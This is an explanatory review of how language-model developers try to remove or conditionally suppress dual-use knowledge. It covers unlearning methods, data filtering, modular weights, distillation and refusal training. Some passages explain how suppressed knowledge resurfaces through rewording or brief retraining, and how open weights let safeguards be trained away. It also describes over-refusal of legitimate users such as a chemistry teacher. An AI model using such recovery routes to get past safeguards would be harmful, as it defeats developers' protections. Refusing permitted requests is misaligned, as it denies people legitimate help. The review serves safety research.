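# Should a language model forget a fact, or forget a context of use?

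## What does it mean to forget a fact, and to forget a context of use?

Dual-use knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Much of chemistry, biology and computer security is dual-use, since the same facts can help a student pass an exam, an engineer run a plant safely and a malicious person plan harm. Large language models hold a great deal of this knowledge. Their developers can try to produce a model that lacks it, or they can leave it in place and stop the model from using it for certain purposes, in certain framings or for certain users. Researchers have called both approaches "forgetting", but they differ in whom they protect against and whom they burden.

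### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token v is then exp(z(v)) divided by the sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u. The model computes the scores using coefficients called weights, which usually number in the billions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly make small changes to the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough sentences about the World Health Organization (WHO), the weights make "1948" a likely continuation of a sentence about the WHO's founding, though nobody entered the date by hand.

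The weights stay the same for every user, but the model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed between prompt and answer, differ with each request. A fact can therefore be stored in the weights and affect the activations only when a prompt triggers it. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, training it more briefly on chosen examples to teach it to hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the knowledge.

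Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting something from a language model is unlike deleting a row from a database. A developer can remove a document from the training text before training, but once the model has trained on it, the document's effect is spread through the weights and mixed with the effects of millions of others. Some of what a model holds was never in any single document. In their example, a school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, although its lessons have ordinary uses.

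### Removal and conditional suppression

Removing knowledge means making it absent from the model's weights, so that no context brings it out. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines this exactly for single facts. Suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and a developer trained a model on text that said so, then ran the same removal procedure on it. If the procedure works, the final weights in the two cases differ only by the randomness of training, and nobody could tell from them which date was true. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U the removal procedure, Y the correct answer, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge, so it excludes facts such as the WHO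 being less than a million years old.

An older definition, which grew out of data protection law, compares the altered model with one retrained from scratch without certain documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for procedures that produce a distribution of models within a chosen distance of the distribution that retraining would produce. Meeting this standard guarantees something about the data, but the knowledge can remain. A model retrained without one chemistry textbook can still explain why reactions overheat if ten other textbooks stayed in the training data. Most of the safety literature uses "unlearning" more loosely, for any change to an already trained model that makes it behave as if it had not learned certain material. This looser sense fits the problem of dual-use knowledge better, but it requires only a change in behavior,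 while the word suggests that the knowledge is gone.

Conditional suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights and stops the model from using it in chosen contexts. A context of use is the purpose and framing of a request for knowledge, together with the user who makes it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a wider family of "suppression-intended" methods, which restrict what a model outputs and accept that it may still encode the material. Some of these methods alter the input, and others alter the activations, the weights or the output scores. Not all of them are conditional. A method can block a topic for every user while leaving the knowledge in the weights, so the chemistry teacher loses the answer and a determined attacker may still get it.

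A method may not achieve what it aims for. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, distinguishes three results: the model stops expressing the knowledge, the knowledge grows weaker in the model's internal representations, or the knowledge is gone from both the outputs and the representations. According to the survey, most methods that work by reversing the training signal achieve only the first, and the third remains an open challenge.

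### Telling absence from silence

A model that gives no useful answer may be refusing, may have stored the answer but be getting it wrong, or may lack the knowledge. These cases can look the same from the outside. As Yoon and colleagues observe, a benchmark that scores a model by how little its replies resemble the correct answer gives full marks to a model that refuses everything, even though a model that had never been trained on the material would often get part of the answer right.

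A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, even when nobody has tried to make the model forget it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage where it originally appeared, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

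Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, look for a better sign of forgetting in the scores z(v) that a model gives each possible next word v. From these they compute the free energy, −T · log Σ exp(z(v)/T), where T is a constant. It is low when the model is confident of its answer and high when it is choosing words nearly at random. This detects more than a check for one forbidden phrase does, but it only measures the response to a particular prompt, and another prompt might elicit what the first did not.

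Three tests of increasing strength make the difference between silence and absence practical:

1. The direct question fails. Someone asks plainly for the knowledge and does not get it. This measures how often an ordinary user would come across it.
2. Every rewording fails. The knowledge stays out of reach in other phrasings, languages and formats. Testers can only sample the possible rewordings, so a good result means that none of those they tried worked.
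3. Cheap retraining fails. A short round of further training, known as a relearning test, does not bring the knowledge back.

Refusal often passes the first test but fails the second. Well-hidden knowledge can go undetected in the second test and reappear in the third. Current unlearning methods often fail the third test because they have hidden knowledge they were supposed to remove.

The third test can mislead, because retraining a model on the missing facts teaches them again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger use facts that can't be guessed from one another. They apply the unlearning method to all of them, retrain the model on some, and test it on the rest. If accuracy on the held-out facts jumps, the retraining cannot have supplied them, so they must still have been in the weights. Without this split, it is hard to say how little retraining would show that the facts had remained, since enough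 retraining would teach them to the model anyway.

### A teacher's question

Suppose a chemistry teacher preparing a lesson and someone with bad intent both ask a model why a reaction can overheat and how chemists purify a product. Chemistry textbooks answer both questions. A reaction overheats when it gives off heat faster than its surroundings carry the heat away, and chemists purify a product by separating it from substances that differ from it in some property.

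If the developer has removed this knowledge, neither the teacher nor the person with bad intent gets a useful answer. The teacher may get a refusal or a fluent but wrong explanation, and the wrong explanation is worse when it concerns laboratory safety. Rewording the question or posing as a teacher doesn't help the person with bad intent, because the model no longer has the knowledge. But that person can still open a textbook, and can paste a page of it into the conversation for the model to explain.

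With conditional suppression, the model answers the teacher in full and refuses the other person, provided that something in the request or the account distinguishes them. The two may well type identical words. If nothing else distinguishes them, a cautious system will refuse both and a permissive one will help both. Refusing the teacher is over-refusal, the rejection of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The knowledge stays in the weights, so the protection is only as reliable as the mechanism that decides when to withhold it.

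If a developer tries to avoid the choice by removing only specialised, hazardous details and keeping the textbook principles, someone must still decide which knowledge counts as hazardous detail. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should "forget" help with weapons ought to lose only step-by-step instructions or the broadly relevant chemistry as well, and they treat this as a policy question that no algorithm can answer. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that a narrow removal may not last, because a model may rebuild the missing piece from harmless knowledge it kept.

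### Facts, concepts and skills

What it means to forget something depends on what is being forgotten. Deeb and Roger's definition fits a fact such as the founding date of the WHO well, because there is one right answer and a tester can check whether it is gone. Even with facts, it can be unclear how far a deletion should reach. Yoon and colleagues raise this question with the example of a model that is told to forget that Paris is the capital of France but might still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital.

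A concept such as overheating links many facts and appears in lessons, accident reports and engineering manuals, so no list of sentences contains all of it, and deleting it would damage everything that depends on it. Kale and Harris (2026) argue in *ConceptGuard* that safety work should make a model lose the harmful applications of a concept and keep the benign ones, rather than delete the concept. Researchers usually specify unlearning with a forget set, the examples a model should lose, and a retain set, the examples on which it should perform as well as before. Existing tests tend to draw the two sets from unrelated facts, but Kale and Harris pair a forget set of 2,583 harmful examples with a retain set of 2,583 benign ones covering the same 68 concepts. Their measure, contextual separation, is the model's helpfulness on the benign requests about a concept minus its harmfulness on the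 harmful ones. A model that has lost the concept entirely scores poorly because, although it is harmless, it is also unhelpful on the benign requests. For concepts, their goal is much closer to forgetting a context of use than to forgetting a fact.

Skills are harder still to delete. Planning a purification and solving an equation are both skills, and a model can have the facts without the skill. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues showed in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that OpenAI's GPT-3 could recite the order of operations in arithmetic but then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. Models no longer make mistakes like that, but the distinction still matters because removing facts does not necessarily remove the skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. Making the model fail on those problems proves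 little if it still solves new ones with the reasoning it learned. Roger is more hopeful and notes that skills also depend on pieces of information. Nobody can write Python without knowing its syntax, so removing the syntax would remove the skill. But removing the skill of planning a purification this way would mean removing the general chemistry that the teacher needs.

### Open and closed weights

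A model has closed weights when outsiders can only send it requests through the developer's servers, and open weights when anyone can download and modify it. With closed weights, the developer can add filters, watch for suspicious accounts and give different users different versions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The WMDP Benchmark* serving an unlearned model to the general public and the unrestricted one to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. The developer would then remove knowledge from one copy of the model and control the context of use by limiting who can access the other.

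Open-weight models cannot enforce guardrails of this sort on their own, as Bogen and colleagues note, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to add any. Suppression trained into the weights is included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. The third test is therefore the one that matters for open weights, while a developer who keeps the weights closed and sells no fine-tuning service can get some protection from a model that does well only on the second.

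Roger's case for removal starts from this weakness of suppression. Suppressed knowledge becomes easy to reach when someone finds a new way in, and no developer can try every way beforehand, but a new way in is no use if the information is gone. He also values removal because developers can measure it with held-out facts, whereas a claim that a model will always decline rests on the attacks that people happened to try. He extends the argument from human misuse to models that might themselves pursue harmful aims, which could do less damage without certain knowledge. He does not think every kind of information is a candidate for removal, since a capable model can work some of it out afresh, and he does not expect the method to restrain a radically superintelligent system.

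The argument is strong for rare, specific facts in models that strangers can modify, but weaker for the teacher's questions, whose answers are in any library. Ren and colleagues hold that limiting harmful knowledge may require only suppressing the output, and that strong guarantees of removal matter for personal data law. The strength of the argument depends largely on whether the concern is a casual chatbot user or a persistent attacker with a copy of the weights.

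### Two measuring instruments

Most experiments on removing hazardous knowledge report two scores. The first comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Specialists wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous material and test its precursors, components and related topics, on the assumption that a model that lacks this knowledge will also lack the more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues think a low score suggests that a model cannot help much with an attack, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it can, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows.

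The second score comes from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a general-knowledge test that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine, again with four options each. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

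Researchers look for a model whose WMDP score falls towards 25% while its MMLU score barely changes. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Yi-34B, an open-weight model, its score on the biology questions fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. Later retraining experiments, including those of Deeb and Roger, recovered much of what the same method had apparently removed from other models. A lower WMDP score shows that a model no longer picks the right option, which is only the first of the three tests.

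MMLU's average can also hide a large loss in one subject. If all 57 subjects count equally, a model can lose 40 points in one of them and see its average drop by only 0.7. Neither test covers the same concept in both a harmful and a benign setting, so Kale and Harris built paired examples that do. For chemistry, Li and colleagues used WMDP only for measurement and did not run unlearning, because they were unsure that the reduction in hazard would outweigh the loss of general ability.

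## How is knowledge kept out of a model or taken out of it?

Before training, a developer can delete the text that would teach the knowledge; during training, they can control which weights learn from that text; and after training, they can alter the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) distinguish preventing a capability from developing, before or during pretraining, from removing it later. Prevention leaves less to undo, but the developer has to decide what the model should lack before seeing what it would have learned.

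### Deleting documents

Data filtering usually relies on a classifier, a program that scores each document for how likely it is to contain unwanted material. The developer picks a threshold, deletes every document that scores above it and pretrains the model on the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted text but also deletes more harmless text. Recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged text that is unwanted. Researchers often combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

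Pretraining collections hold hundreds of millions of documents, so filtering has to use little computation per document. The filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* sends a document to a classifier only if it contains at least two of about 6,000 listed terms, which keeps the extra computation below 1%. Companies also filter their data, though they publish little about it. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

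In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They first compared several classifiers, including a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. They also trained a "canary" model on harmful text and flagged documents that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did, and they tried simple word counts and a list of names. They had no labelled documents for testing, so they had Claude generate harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering MMLU science questions. The large model reached an F1 of 0.96 and the small one 0.94. They used the small one because running the large model over the whole collection would have cost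 too much.

The ranking did not hold on real text. When Chen and colleagues combined the two classifiers in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on all the data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. Adding the list of names to the small classifier made no consistent difference, so they used the small classifier by itself.

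They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions, and on prose and code did not drop significantly. Mathematics results were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

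This is a small effect on a model that had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues also used WMDP results to choose the filter, which may make the final figure look slightly better than it should. They left relearning tests to future work and do not report a trend with model size or an attempt to train the filtered model to refuse.

### Deleting single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied all three questions. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (weights) on educational web pages. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the forget domain and tried to preserve neighbouring subjects, especially biology.

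Their main change was to filter tokens instead of documents. An article about farming may contain two sentences about a disease, and a document filter must either keep those sentences or remove the whole article. About 77% of the documents in their collection contained at least one medical token. In the documents that their document classifier marked as medical, half the tokens were not medical.

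Filtering tokens requires token-level labels, which are rare. Rathi and Radford made them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular theme. Claude picked out the medical features based on short descriptions of them, and about 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule lets the method catch a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", instead of just the technical word. This procedure was too slow for the full collection, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. The classifier reads in both directions because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on the words around it. It reached an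 F1 of 0.89.

They withheld the marked tokens in two ways. Training normally lowers the loss, the average of −log p(t) over all tokens, where p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t before seeing it. Loss masking instead minimizes −Σ m(t) · log p(t), where m(t) is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something from reading the medical words.

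Rathi and Radford found that token filtering did less damage than document filtering to what models learned about biology. They varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Whenever the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, the token-filtered models predicted biology text better.

Both kinds of filtering also had more effect on larger models. The largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. These factors can be very large even when the difference in prediction is moderate, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Results on test questions are easier to interpret. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Token filtering lowered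 their biology scores slightly and did not affect their scores in other subjects. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering had more effect on larger protein models.

The token-filtered models gave correct open-ended answers to common health questions far less often than the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. Many of the answers were fluent but made no sense. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, for example, the filtered models answered that a cold means a low temperature. A user who knew no medicine might not always notice these mistakes, which is a reason to also train a filtered model to refuse such questions.

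To measure relearning, they fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on unwanted text. To recover, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one with loss masking 3 times as many, and the one with document filtering 1.5 times as many. The RMU model recovered fastest even though it started out much worse at predicting medical text than any filtered model. For every method, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their pretraining, but the decline was steeper for RMU.

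Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The result for token removal may be surprising, because earlier work on toxic language had found that models which had seen less of it were harder to train to handle it well.

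Their explanation is that a model can refuse a whole subject that was filtered out of its training just by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic language, however, consists largely of familiar words used in unfamiliar ways. In a further test that supports this explanation, token filtering left small models' activations about as informative as before on whether a text was medical, but less informative on whether it concerned neurology or infectious disease. A developer can therefore teach such a model to decline to discuss medicine in general, but will have trouble teaching it to decline one branch and discuss another.

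Even a modest rise in the labels' error rate made filtering considerably less effective, although a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier with some loss of general ability. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it only after 40% of training.

They do not present filtering as a complete answer for dual-use knowledge. They consider it imprecise there, because the developer is concerned with what users can get the model to do, and the classifier sorts texts only by what they are about. Like Li and colleagues, they would reserve a full model for trusted users. The developer could make it by training the filtered model on the missing material.

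### Blurring chemical data

Deleting data does not stop a model from inferring what was deleted. *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) addressed this problem in chemistry before most of the work on language models. It considers models that predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Researchers want to share the measurements used to train these models, because accurate predictions help them avoid making harmful products by accident, but the same measurements could help someone search for harmful molecules.

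A model trained without the sensitive molecules may still extrapolate to the region they would have covered, and the owner of the data can't control how well it does so. Campbell and colleagues proposed keeping the sensitive entries and adding random noise only to them. The owner can add noise to a molecule's measured property or to its description. Noise in the property makes predictions in the sensitive region erratic, though still right on average. Noise in the description also makes them systematically wrong, because it flattens the relationship between structure and property, which makes extreme values the hardest to predict.

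They confirmed this on a simple curve and on a small neural network trained with artificial data, then turned to a network that predicts a real molecular property. In the small network, noise in x caused larger errors in the sensitive region than omission did. Omission often caused enough error to be useful, but on the simple curve it also made predictions outside the sensitive region less stable. Developers have still mostly preferred omission since then, and Maiwald and colleagues describe it as the usual safeguard for biological models. The chemical method does not transfer easily to language models because they learn from prose, where a corrupted safety-relevant fact could mislead an honest reader.

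### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering produces a model that never had the knowledge, so a developer who also wants a knowledgeable version must train twice. Filtering also fails wherever the classifier misses something. Researchers have tried to solve both problems by letting the model learn everything while controlling where in the network the unwanted knowledge is stored.

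Each training step computes a gradient, which gives how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed multiplying parts of this calculation by a mask that depends on the text. In most of their applications, the mask is made up of ones, which let the learning signal through, and zeros, which block it. A developer can use the mask to steer what the model learns from one set of documents into one region of the network, and later delete that region.

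Shilov, Cloud and colleagues refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by reserving a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest experiment, this part was 1 of 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights. The reserved weights are off during training on text labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the normal way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. A copy saved before that step still has the knowledge, so one training run produces versions with and without it.

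The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes, which are common. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. When a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as from any other. With reserved weights, training on the labelled examples first specialises those weights in the unwanted subject. Similar unlabelled text then also changes mainly those weights, because they respond to it most strongly. Cloud and colleagues predicted this effect, which they called absorption, and Shilov and colleagues confirmed it by measuring which weights unlabelled text would change most.

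An experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish measured how much unwanted knowledge stays in a model after deletion when some of the unwanted text is unlabeled. Spanish was the unwanted subject. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as a normal model trained on fewer than 1 million tokens of it. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

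A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model of 254 million parameters, with biology as the unwanted subject. At any given level of general ability, the model with reserved weights predicted biology text less well than models trained on data filtered to remove biology articles, or biology together with medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as after the stricter filter, compared with 85 million after the weaker filter and 13 million after RMU. The models were small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

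*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Every layer gets a small module for each sensitive subject. The modules receive the same input as the ordinary part of the layer, and the outputs of those that are switched on are added to its output. During training, text about virology, for example, always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the shared weights. The developer then switches on only the modules that a given user has permission to use. With four modules, one training run allows 16 combinations.

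Their main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised software. They compared it with five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computation to train. The modular model came close to the filtered models in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lacked. It also resisted relearning about as well as they did in a short test that a conventional unlearning method failed. The test used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it provides little evidence of how the model would withstand an attacker who trained it for longer.

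Roland and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute. They trained a shared model without the sensitive subjects, then added a small set of extra weights for each one. This worked about as well as the modules for one subject at a time, but performance generally suffered when they switched on several sets together, which did not happen with the modules.

The completeness of the labels made a larger difference. Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of normal training that would have produced the same loss, so a score of 1 means that nothing was removed. With only half the data labeled, the modular model scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, and the filtered models scored 0.85. With complete labels, filtering remains the standard that the modular model approximates.

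The modular and filtered models both fell further behind on the removed subject as they grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though each result at 2 billion parameters and above comes from a single run. Roland and colleagues have not tested how well the modules survive the later fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They also concede that there may be no method that can separate subjects that overlap heavily. A virology module can hold knowledge specific to virology, but the general biology that virology depends on must still be in the shared weights.

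### Unlearning: changing a finished model

Filtering and modules both require a developer to plan a pretraining run around the removal. Unlearning starts from an existing model and usually needs only a few examples and a short round of further training. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, describe the usual objective as a sum, L = L_F + λ · L_R. Training lowers L, where L_F rewards failure on the forget set, L_R rewards unchanged behavior on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Most methods share this form and differ mainly in how they define L_F.

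**Gradient ascent with a retain term** raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. L_F is minus the usual loss on the forget set, and L_R is the usual loss on the retain set. The model becomes steadily less likely to produce the forget text. But L_F has no lower limit, because the probability of a sentence can always fall further. Training therefore keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped producing the sentence, and may damage abilities that share the same weights.

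**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** treats the forget text as a rejected answer and makes smaller updates as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO takes L_F to be the average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. This loss approaches its lower limit of zero as r shrinks. NPO multiplies each example's gradient-ascent update by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start, when r is 1. If β is 1, this factor has dropped to about a fiftieth once the answer is a hundred times less likely. Kale and Harris tested a variant, SimNPO, that penalises harmful answers without comparing the model with the version before unlearning.

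**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, applies its losses to the model's activations rather than its output. The developer picks a random direction u and a size c. Let M(t) be the model's activations for token t at a chosen layer, and M₀(t) the original model's activations there. L_F is the squared distance between the activations and the random target, ‖M(t) − c·u‖², summed over the forget text, and L_R is the sum of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the retain text. As training lowers both terms, hazardous text comes to produce meaningless activations at that layer, so the later layers get no useful information about the topic. Other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

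A simpler approach called MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible next token about the same probability on text it should forget, so that its predictions there carry no information.

All of these objectives specify what the model should compute or output when it processes the forget text. They don't require the information to be removed from the weights, so a model can satisfy them by learning a small change that bypasses knowledge it still has. RMU makes this easy because developers commonly apply it to only a few layers. Rathi and Radford, for instance, changed only three layers in the middle of each model.

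The balance λ is also hard to set. Atil and colleagues found that the best value varied so much between models that they let the training process adjust it. In their experiments on toxic language, it ended at 0.41 for one model and 78 for another of about the same size. A developer therefore cannot just copy a value that worked for another model.

### Copying the behavior into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something has actually forgotten it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, which they called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical predictions on both languages. But when they trained both on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language far faster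 than the oracle did, which showed that its weights had kept something from its Korean training that no longer appeared in its answers.

They gave the same imitation task to a new model with random weights. This model also learned to match the oracle's predictions, but it then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two imitators differed only in their starting weights.

This suggests a way to turn suppression into removal. In distillation, a standard method for making copies of a model that take less compute to run, a "student" learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". Training lowers the divergence Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to token v. Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then distil it into a student with random weights. The student's training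 data may well include Korean text, but the student learns to match the teacher's predictions there, which are close to useless. Knowledge that stays hidden in the teacher's weights doesn't reach the student, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs.

Distillation worked with gradient ascent, MaxEnt and RMU, both for removing Korean and for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The student always relearned the removed material more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes about as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The result depended on how well the teacher had been unlearned. RMU did worst in arithmetic. Before distillation, it had cut the teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and had left more multiplication and division in place.

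Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a partly randomized copy of the unlearned model. They mixed the unlearned weights θ with random noise N to get (1 − α)·θ + α·s·N, where s sets the size of the noise, and then repaired the damaged model by distillation. Raising α from 0 toward 1 replaces more of the original weights with noise. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The method also needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

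The results on hazardous knowledge are more mixed. With Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, the method slowed relearning of the biology and cybersecurity material in WMDP, but the MMLU score fell by almost 5 points on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They expect a developer with more resources to do better, but they haven't shown this. The argument also depends on the unlearned teacher's outputs being free of the removed knowledge, because the student can learn any part of the answer that the teacher still reveals in some phrasings.

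### Losing knowledge and losing a manner of speaking

Developers use unlearning against both toxic language and dangerous knowledge, often with the same objective. Atil and colleagues argue that sharing an objective is a mistake because models represent the two differently. Earlier studies had traced the recall of a fact to particular words and layers, such as the layers that process the subject of a sentence. Toxicity is a tendency in how the model writes, and Atil and colleagues found signs of it throughout the network. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to find the direction that best separated toxic from ordinary text. These directions mostly had little in common across layers, so no single direction captured toxicity at every layer.

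They built a separate objective for each problem. For dangerous knowledge, they modified RMU to control only the direction of the activations, not their size. For toxicity, they chose nine layers spread through the network and made L_F the sum of (Mᵢ · dᵢ)², where Mᵢ are the activations at layer i and dᵢ is the toxic direction there. The sum is zero when the activations at each chosen layer have no component in that layer's toxic direction. Unlike RMU, this objective leaves the other components of the activations unchanged, so the model can still understand a rude sentence and reply to it.

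An RMU-style objective reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3% on four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the multi-layer objective reduced it by 6% to 24%. The knowledge objective was less consistent. It beat standard RMU on three models on a combined score for forgetting and general ability, in one case by 0.43 to 0.40. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.00, below the model's score of 0.29 before any unlearning.

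The toxicity result is good evidence that one objective does not suit both problems. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, since the new objective differs from RMU in several ways, including the number of layers it acts on. Atil and colleagues also judged the models only by their answers and ran no relearning test, so either objective may have hidden what it was meant to remove.

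## How is a model trained to keep knowledge but not use it in some contexts?

Filtering and unlearning withhold an answer from a chemistry teacher as well as from someone with bad intent. To keep the answer available to the teacher, a developer can leave the knowledge in the model's weights and train the model to respond differently depending on part of its input, such as the question, an instruction or a special marker.

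### Refusal training

The usual starting point is refusal training. Developers collect questions that the model should decline, write a refusal for each, and fine-tune the model on these pairs along with ordinary questions and helpful answers. Training makes a refusal r to a question q more likely by lowering −log p(r | q). A variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two answers to each question, a preferred refusal and a rejected helpful answer. Let a be the log of the ratio between the preferred answer's current probability and its probability when training began, and let b be the same quantity for the rejected answer. DPO lowers −log σ(β(a − b)), where β is a positive constant and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the helpful answer.

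These objectives don't specify which feature of a question should lead to a refusal. Any feature that separates the hazardous questions from the ordinary ones will lower the loss, and vocabulary is often enough. If most of the hazardous questions mention viruses and few of the ordinary ones do, the model can fit its training data by refusing any question about viruses, including a student's question about vaccines.

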